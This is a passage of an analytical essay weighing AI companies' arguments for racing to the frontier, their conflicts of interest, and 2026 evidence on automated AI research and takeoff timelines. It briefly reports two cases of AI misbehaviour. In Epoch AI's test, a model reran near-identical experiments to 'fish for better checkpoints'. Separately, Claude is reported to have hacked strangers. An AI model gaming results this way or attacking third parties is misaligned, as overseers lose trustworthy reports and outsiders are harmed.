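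Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion, but two of the three authors are the same, so this isn't independent support. They add that history gives reason for suspicion, since groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies have exaggerated foreign threats in past arms races. The critics have interests too, since they study AI's dangers for a living, but they have much less money at stake than the companies.

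### Would China build it anyway?

The best reply to these arguments is that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by spending extra time making AI safe. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. His financial interests closely match his argument, although the essay came first.

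In the simple model, a lead that raised the chance of winning from 50% to 80% would raise the tolerable risk at v = 0.5 from 40% to 50%. Spending the lead on safety would also lower the actual risk. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would be safe. They also think China might attack before it lost the race. The argument for gaining a lead works only if the leader slows down at some point, so a company that uses it should say how large a lead would be enough. In his proposal for pacing, Amodei at least offers to spend some of the lead.

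The reply also assumes that China will build advanced AI whatever America does. China's published plans give this limited support. According to Transformer, the national AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. *What the interrogation of Jensen Huang is really all about* (2026) describes China's ambitions as bold and ultracompetitive, with massive state funding. Both descriptions can be right, because a government can want the world's leading AI industry without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

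Chinese companies are a better reason to worry than Chinese plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In July 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked above most models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic's May paper had already described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. Critics who say that China isn't in the race have to explain results like these.

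But keeping up with a leader is easier than replacing one. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and much less money. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of building their models by distilling its own. Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, which makes a competitor's success look like theft. Yet the accusation weakens the race argument, because to the extent that Chinese laboratories learn from American models, slower American progress would slow them down too.

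If American laboratories quit for good, Chinese ones would probably keep going and would be likely to pass today's frontier eventually, even with fewer chips and nobody to copy. The race argument is therefore fairly strong against a permanent American halt that asks nothing of China. It is much weaker against a slowdown shorter than the American lead, or against a limit that applies only as long as China accepts the same one. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by calling for cooperation, which is easy to say. A serious offer that included inspections would better test whether China would race regardless, and American companies that are sure it would should have little to fear from making that offer.

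## Checking the argument for being at the frontier

A company that doubts the race argument can still use the frontier argument, that having one of the most capable models lets it do more for safety. People who make this argument usually combine four claims, which need different evidence and require different positions in the industry.

| Claim | Position it requires | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
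| Safety research needs the strongest models | Close to the front | Whether researchers could have gotten the same results on weaker or older models |
| Rivals copy a leader's safety practices | Respected, perhaps in front | Whether rivals adopted a practice after the leader did and without legal pressure |
| A leader has political influence | Large and successful | Which laws it helped pass or weaken, and whether groups without models did as much |
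| A careful leader displaces a careless one | In front | Whether rivals lose ground or just speed up |

Only the last claim clearly requires first place.

AI companies also have ordinary business reasons to want to be at the frontier. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, which developers of open models, mainly in China, then imitate. A laboratory that settled for second-rate models would have to compete with free ones. The argument for being at the frontier therefore matches the companies' commercial interests very closely, and a company's own belief in the argument is weak evidence for it.

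### Research on the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to know how those methods change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. A footnote added that buying access to another company's model isn't enough, because a laboratory has to develop its own model to look inside it or retrain it.

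That footnote is out of date, because anyone can now download a strong open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and inspect or retrain it. Amodei has also proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Retraining the largest models still takes more computing power than most universities can afford, but people outside the leading companies can do much more than they could in 2023.

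Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back because of its hacking abilities, supports the research claim. Anthropic could study those abilities and give defenders time to prepare because it had the model first. A laboratory a year behind would have learned about them from somebody else. But Anthropic discovered this danger by creating it, so it deserves only partial credit for the warning.

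A fairer test would be to take the most useful safety results of the past two years and count those that researchers could have obtained on a model six or twelve months older. If they could have obtained most of them, a company could fall back several months without losing much. *Core views* warned only against leaving safety researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". *The Checklist*, a later safety plan written from Anthropic's point of view, says the work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology", which the company could lose by failing to find enough chips or botching a major training run. Both documents give reasons to keep up with the frontier, which a company can do without leading.

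### Influence on rivals and lawmakers

In Amodei's version of the second claim, which he calls the "race to the top", a company raises the standard for everyone else by showing that AI can be built responsibly. The most promising example is the safety framework, in which a lab describes the safeguards it will need before its models reach certain levels of capability. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

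Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks at rival laboratories don't prove that Anthropic caused them, since all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. The dates fit Amodei's account, but they raise a problem for the idea that a company has to lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model in 2023, so if OpenAI copied Anthropic, it copied a company with a weaker model.

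A leader can also set a bad example. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and any rival that copied its original framework can copy that change too.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It also describes commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy. These concessions are stronger evidence than the same claims would be from Anthropic, because they don't help the essay's case.

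There is good evidence that Anthropic has political influence. In June 2026 the company released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and Amodei promised it "substantial financial backing". Few nonprofits could do the same. It is less clear that Anthropic always uses its influence for safety. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's published ideas into legislative language and left out some of what the company would like to see in law. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the bill was not clearly better than nothing, because it would have overridden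 so much state law.

Policymakers also listen to people without frontier models. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026), a deep learning pioneer who runs a nonprofit, recalls briefing the United Nations Security Council on recent AI incidents. Altman and Amodei spoke on the same subject, and he found their speeches very similar to his own. Some of the officials behind the American chip controls of 2022 came from research centers that had never trained a frontier model. Money and fame both help a company get lawmakers' attention, but it can have them without having the best model.

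### Whether a careful company displaces a careless one

Suppose a careful company would build very powerful AI with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careless one with a 20% risk. If the careful company stays out, a careless one builds it first and the risk is 20%. If the careful company competes and has a 40% chance of building it first, the average risk falls to 16% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%). But another competitor makes everyone hurry. If hurrying adds more than 4 percentage points to that average, the careful company has increased the risk by competing.

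| Risk if a rival gets there first | Added risk at which competing stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 points |
| 15% | 2 points |
| 12% | 0.8 points |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on a company's opinion of its rivals. The worse it thinks they are, the more acceleration it can excuse. The calculation also shows a tension between two of the four claims. If the race to the top works, rivals become more careful, and there is less to gain by beating them. The company could take credit for improving them, but it would have less reason to stay in front.

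People disagree about how much Anthropic has sped up AI development. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the effect was significant because Anthropic pushed the frontier itself, pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and helped China, whose laboratories distilled Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Google would have competed with each other anyway, so Anthropic is responsible for only part of their speed, and Zarkesh does not estimate how much.

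The case for displacement is easier to make about individual workers. In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, the blogger awestover advises people who work on AI capability and can't be persuaded to do something else to work at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as second choice. This advice makes sense for people who would otherwise do the same work at a less careful company, but less sense for people drawn into the field by Anthropic's success.

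Getting there first also helps only if the leader does something useful with its lead. CA23 interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, then using its lead for safety research. The essay predicts that the lead will be less than a month. If that is right, winning would bring little benefit, and the company would have sped up AI development for years to get it.

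### From keeping up to leading

Zarkesh describes three stages in Anthropic's strategy. At first the company wasn't sure it should do capability research at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. He joined in October 2024, so his account of the early years is probably secondhand, but *Core views* supports his description of the second stage. Anthropic wrote there that it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress, though it did not promise to stay behind the frontier. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public.

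By October 2026, a critic's case against Anthropic included the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better, but he still argues that a company has much more influence at the frontier.

Whether the belief or the interest came first depends on the part of the argument. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and the research claim was already central in March 2023. Selection explains these beliefs well. The case for leading became prominent later, when Anthropic had far more to gain from it. According to Dubach, the company raised $124 million in its first funding round in May 2021, and investors valued it at $183 billion by September 2025 and $380 billion by February 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put its value at $1.5 trillion at the November listing.

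Amodei says the strategy has "always been" the race to the top. *Core views on AI safety* has very little about it, apart from a hope that making safer models more valuable would encourage other developers to invest in safety. In his notes on the document, Matuschak complained that Anthropic hadn't explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its work. He also found no discussion of the incentives facing Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, all of whom would be under enormous pressure to accelerate. Anthropic wrote that its expectation of rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development", but it didn't raise the same doubt about its strategy. Amodei may already have held his view when the document was written, but the company's public case has since changed from mostly research to mostly influence.

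The recommendation also moved toward Anthropic's financial interest, which is the kind of change the changed-interest step is meant to detect. Part of this shift has a decent innocent explanation. Holding Claude back in 2022 could slow the public race, but after ChatGPT appeared that November, the race was under way whatever Anthropic did. That is a good reason to stop holding back and start keeping up, but a weaker reason to lead. Amodei's reason for leading is that he has "learned repeatedly" that the race to the top works better from the frontier. His claim would be easier to believe if he named occasions when rivals ignored Anthropic while it was behind and followed it once it was ahead.

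### Zarkesh on distrust

Shaya Zarkesh did research at Anthropic on training models to use computers and later led a team that built infrastructure for its researchers. He quit about three months before publishing his letter on November 26, 2026. He still believes that Anthropic's founding premise was sincere, that the company selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

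In his account, that sincerity is part of the problem. People who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. He gradually became disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

Much of Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI. If it viewed them more charitably, it would have a harder time justifying its own acceleration on safety grounds. He felt the same pressure, because he had been proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling to consider that it might have made the world worse. Although he was already questioning Anthropic's impact, he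 did not fully appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

He also gives the company a good deal of credit for its alignment research, its work with politicians and its outside evaluators, and for delaying the next large training run and moving many capability researchers to safety. But he finds it hard to justify Anthropic's net effect on the world, partly because he thinks its hawkish view of competitors and China has hampered cooperation.

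The letter is unusually good evidence about how people inside Anthropic reason, because Zarkesh describes a bias in himself that he had reason to hide. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralyzed him at the company three years earlier, which suggests that the pressure existed before the largest fortunes did. Bengio's letter quotes another former employee, Jacob Coxon, who thought many of his colleagues stayed out of fatalism. They had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, so they could stay without believing the frontier argument.

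Zarkesh's new view may also be biased. Since leaving, he has had hundreds of conversations with people at other laboratories, people in AI safety and journalists, who could influence him as easily as his old colleagues could. He treats OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures (a measure of how well a model predicts text) as a conciliatory gesture, though he admits the measure may favor OpenAI.

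Rivals may be untrustworthy even if Anthropic has an incentive to distrust them. CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved in ordinary ways than OpenAI's, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. The useful test for motivated reasoning is whether Anthropic's opinion of a competitor improves when the competitor does something Anthropic had asked for.

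### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, asked in October 2026 what kind of company Anthropic really was. Mowshowitz sets out Calvin's nine complaints. Four were about growth: Anthropic's in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy use of that power to speed up AI research, and Claude's "leading" role in 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Two were about its safety framework, which had lost its unilateral commitments and gained a weaker companion framework that sets no binding rules for models used inside the company.

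The other three were the remark about second place, the leaked draft bill, and a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude hacked strangers, and denied that the incidents showed misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.

Amodei replied at length and without hostility. He thought something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism nearly every day. But he argued that many of the things Calvin disliked followed from the race to the top, which he said is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He called the growth items ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended the changes to the safety framework as necessary for flexibility and took responsibility for mistakes in the last three cases.

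He then gave his own list of nine things that Anthropic had done over the past year at a cost to its business:

- It helped pass SB 53, a California AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version when regulation was very unpopular.
- It put strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models, after concerning results in trials and potential attempts at misuse.
- It delayed the release of Mythos, by four months according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.
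- It refused to sell to companies controlled from China.
- It supported export controls.
- It clashed with the Pentagon.
- It published extensive reports on its models and their risks.
- It released Amodei's June essay on AI policy.
- It made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these actions. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial and doesn't think any of the actions was a scheme, though he believes other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. Two of the items, the export controls and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, also put competitors at a disadvantage. Even so, a company that cared only about money would probably not have done all nine, and the list is good evidence that Anthropic's concern for safety is sincere.

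It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic has to lead, because a company with the third-best model could have done most of the same things. To show that it wants the lead for the sake of safety, Anthropic would have to give up some of that lead when safety required it. Holding Claude back in 2022, when the company was much smaller, is a fair example. Delaying Mythos is another, although Anthropic kept the model for its own use and for selected partners.

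The latest example came after Amodei's reply. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic announced it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8% on the day's news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors apparently weren't afraid that the company would fall behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, which suggests the investors were right.

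### Soares and the MisAnthropic Statement

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power "to change the circumstances". A company that builds superintelligence only because it can't stop the race should want very badly for someone to stop the race.

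Anthropic does part of what this requires, since Amodei has asked for laws that would slow the whole industry. But he also calls a pause undesirable, so lack of choice isn't his only reason for building AI. That weakens Soares's criticism as a charge of hypocrisy. It also means the case for Anthropic has to include the good that Amodei expects from AI, not only the claim that "someone worse would build it anyway."

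Soares thinks the company's leaders avoid the subject in public. In September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on television whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei responded by insisting that Coxon, who had recently resigned, wasn't primarily worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", which is a strange description of the 10% to 25% he has given elsewhere. He turned a question about AI into one about other companies, which is also what one would expect if Zarkesh is right.

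*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, is much harsher. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organized the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the signers disagreed on almost everything else (quoted in Constantin, *'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026).

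The statement's signers do seem to have different interests. They include Soares, the leaders of PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among colleagues at one company, although they all endorsed the same few sentences, which somebody else had written. The statement's factual charges are stronger than its relevance to the frontier argument, because Anthropic could fail to be safe and still be safer than whoever would replace it at the frontier. The signers would probably disagree about what should happen if Anthropic fell behind, and the statement doesn't address it.

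### The critics' interests

Some signers would gain if people trusted Anthropic less. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor, and now runs another company, River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which benefits when people use open models instead of Anthropic's closed ones. George Hotz and Verdon run technology companies too. But of the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website, about half are academics and only about ten run or fund technology businesses, so removing all ten would hardly change the list. The Center for AI Safety also has an interest, because it is a nonprofit that depends on donors, and a public fight just before a record share offering brings it attention. But that was also when investors most needed to hear the criticism.

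Bengio's letter is a closer match in interests. He admits he minimized colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out, and he now tells staff who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. The letter also describes LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he had a plan to secure billions more. He wrote that LawZero lacked time "and people like you".

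The order of events is in his favor, because he turned against his own field more than two years before he had a nonprofit to staff. The change also meant giving up a comfortable view of his career. But his past confession doesn't protect him from a new bias, because his reputation and sense of doing good now depend on the opposite conclusion.

Bengio's argument is also incomplete. He grants that frontier staff have far more information and resources than the public, which is a reason to stay, but replies that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough. Whether leaving would help depends on who would fill the jobs and whether the departures would slow the company. If a laboratory replaced its most careful researchers with less careful ones and kept its pace, the advice would backfire. If LawZero eventually produces important safety research with public money, that will be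 evidence against the idea that such research needs a company selling frontier models.

The critic with the least to gain may be awestover, who decided he had been too hard on Anthropic. He used to object that Amodei was building superintelligent AI despite thinking it had a substantial chance of causing something close to human extinction. His reasons for preferring Anthropic and Google DeepMind to OpenAI include their safety teams, better safety culture and expensive signals of concern.

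### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI used the frontier argument before Anthropic existed. It wrote in its 2018 charter that advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capability. Some of its employees then decided that its leaders weren't careful enough and left to found Anthropic. OpenAI's founders had themselves worried in 2015 about leaving advanced AI to Google, which owned DeepMind. In both cases, people who distrusted the leading laboratory started another one, and all three are now racing. Google DeepMind needs the argument least for raising money, because Google can pay for its research out of other businesses.

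Bengio writes that each of the three American companies claims to be the only one that will deploy advanced AI morally. At most one of them can be right, so their claims deserve at most one-third confidence on average. Evidence about their conduct can raise the figure for one company and lower it for the others, and the available evidence seems to favor Anthropic over OpenAI. But being somewhat safer than OpenAI is much easier than being the only company that can be trusted with the lead. If the risks are as close as 10% and 12%, even a slight acceleration of AI development would cancel the benefit of having the safer company ahead.

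## Checking claims about takeoff speed and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. It is separate from a forecast of takeoff speed, since someone could expect human-level AI in 2050 and superintelligence a month later. The frontier argument depends on both forecasts, because a lead of a few months matters more in a fast takeoff, and speeding up the field does more damage if little time is left.

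### What makes a takeoff fast or slow

Recursive self-improvement can speed up or slow down. Each improvement makes the AI a faster researcher, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so the next improvement takes more work.

Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research and needs six months to double its own research ability. It then gets twice as much done each month. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one, it will take 4.5 months (6 × 1.5 ÷ 2). In general:

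time for the next doubling = time for the last one × (increase in research needed ÷ increase in research speed)

| Increase in research needed per doubling | Increase in research speed per doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 18 months | 23 months |
| 2 times | 2 times | 30 months | 5 years |
| 3 times | 2 times | 6.6 years | 57 years |
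| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 35 months | 7 years |

Ten doublings, which make the AI about a thousand times as able, could take two years or most of a human lifetime, depending on how quickly research gets harder. The bottom row adds a shortage of computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so with a fixed number of chips, doubling the AI's ability might make research only 1.4 times as fast. The shortage alone turns an accelerating takeoff into one where each doubling takes slightly longer than the last.

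These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI write that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it.

Takeoff speed depends partly on whether each new model opens up enough new kinds of research. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* suggests that AI may make the easiest gains first and then slow down. It cites a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agents found real improvements to a training program. But these were things like adjusted settings and even a different random seed, which is not much of a discovery. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* argues that a smarter model can make improvements that an earlier one couldn't. It predicts rapid gains when models have only recently learned to do many kinds of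 useful work.

As long as people do part of the research, they limit its speed. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 20% at the old pace, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times as fast. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that AI could already automate a major part of AI research, mainly the engineering. Replying to a reader, he conceded that he had little evidence that AI could produce big new scientific insights, but he thought better engineering alone would still make some companies much faster.

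A fast takeoff inside laboratories could have slow effects elsewhere, because hospitals and law firms have to change how they work before they can use AI well. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) predicts roughly the reverse. Laboratories have concentrated on automating their own research, so they experience AI's progress gradually. Other occupations have seen little of that progress and could change abruptly when laboratories start to automate them.

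### What OpenAI, Epoch AI and METR measured in 2026

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As recently as May, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. But OpenAI acknowledged that heavy use of AI doesn't show that research has sped up by the same amount, and noted that experiments per researcher rose while the company's computing power also grew greatly. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

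A second OpenAI report under the same title, from November, estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. They were much better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI benefits when investors believe it is progressing quickly, so disclosing these failures makes its reported successes somewhat easier to believe.

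In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could come up with a useful new idea. They gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as effective as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how slowly its method trained. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

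Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they call recent progress exceptionally fast. They compared the models with only one human technique, and laboratories have since released stronger models.

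To assess the pace of a whole company, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 when they included other laboratories' models.

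METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers.

It is unusually hard to tell whether Anthropic benefits from a high or a low estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. A high estimate might impress investors, but a doubling of the pace would reach a warning threshold in the company's own safety policy. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic wrote that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that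 the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it also suited the company because it placed the speedup below the threshold.

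Surveys of staff need particular care. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an experiment in which software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but thought the tools were making them faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much it helps them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggested that the best models on September 1 could complete tasks up to 26.7 hours long 80% of the time. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal data was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Some of the tasks that researchers gave their agents may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are, and Anthropic's models may be ahead of OpenAI's.

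Naam and METR could both be roughly right. A researcher can give a problem to twenty agents, throw away the failed attempts and still finish early. AI could therefore double the pace of research well before anyone would trust it to do a day's work alone.

### Who forecasts what

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These forecasts help companies raise money, since investors will pay more for a laboratory that may soon automate much of the economy. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives companies a reason to take people out of the research process.

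**The AI Futures Project**, which produced *AI 2027*, expects even faster progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it with no human researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

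The group's main interest is its reputation, since it became known for a scenario with 2027 in its name. The new forecast has "After All" in its subtitle. METR's report was the biggest influence on the forecast. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, then AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). The group's most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Its methods now give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several start from data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

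**MIRI**, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. They think AI could become superhuman suddenly and would then kill everyone, so they want development to stop. Their book gives no date. MIRI depends on donors who take this danger seriously, and its leaders have staked their reputations on it. Measurements of gradual progress hardly test their forecast, because AI could improve steadily for years before crossing the kind of threshold they describe. The 2026 data therefore don't refute the forecast or give it much support.

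Mechanize is a start-up that sells tools for training AI to do software engineering, and its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. Its founders expect automation to be gradual and inevitable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled his April 2025 interview with two of them "AGI is still 30 years away". Mechanize can't be blamed for causing automation if it is inevitable, and the company has less reason to stop if it is gradual.

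Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They recommend making society more resilient instead of imposing drastic limits on AI. Their stake in this view is their reputation and audience, since their website now has the same name as the essay. In 2026 the site published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes two case studies where agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

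| Group | Latest forecast | Recommendation | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leaders | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI) | Build it, with safeguards | Capital, market position |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | Pause, or at least slow down | Reputation, audience |
| MIRI | Sudden takeoff, no date | Stop | Donations, reputation |
| Mechanize | Gradual automation over decades | Build it | Sales, equity |
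| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic change over decades | Build resilience | Reputation, audience |

The 2026 measurements of how fast AI research is moving fit the claims of the laboratories and the AI Futures Project better than those of Mechanize. Agents' success at two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and METR found a large speedup, so OpenAI's goal of March 2028 no longer looks like mere salesmanship. But Epoch AI's test and the amount of human help that OpenAI's agents needed are evidence against full automation within a few months. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is plausible, but calling it likely means relying a lot on one heavily redacted report.

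The measurements are weak evidence about takeoff after that, because they show how much AI helps now and not how quickly research will get harder. METR found no clear bottleneck, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the economy, since these studies didn't measure how quickly other businesses adopt AI.

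Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, because people inside the labs had been saying for some time that it was happening. These insiders knew more about it than outsiders did, so their forecasts about the next year of AI research are more credible than their conflict of interest alone would suggest.

### MIRI's salaries and Mechanize's business

After Mechanize's founders published an essay attacking Yudkowsky and Soares's book, some readers argued online about which side was more biased. One found it hard to read the founders in good faith because their business was to accelerate AI. Another replied that MIRI was paying Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that their donors would probably leave if the two men announced that the risk was very low.

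Those salaries are large for a nonprofit, but they bias the two men only to the extent that they would earn less if they changed their views. Soares was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could probably earn more by returning to industry. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, thought Yudkowsky could easily find another job at $600,000. Barnett conceded that he stood to profit far more from his own views than Yudkowsky did from his. Barnett's critics expected him to become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

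One reader pointed out that if people's indifference to money beyond a comfortable salary excuses Yudkowsky, it would excuse Altman and Amodei too. It would also excuse Mechanize's founders, who could have lived comfortably on their previous salaries.

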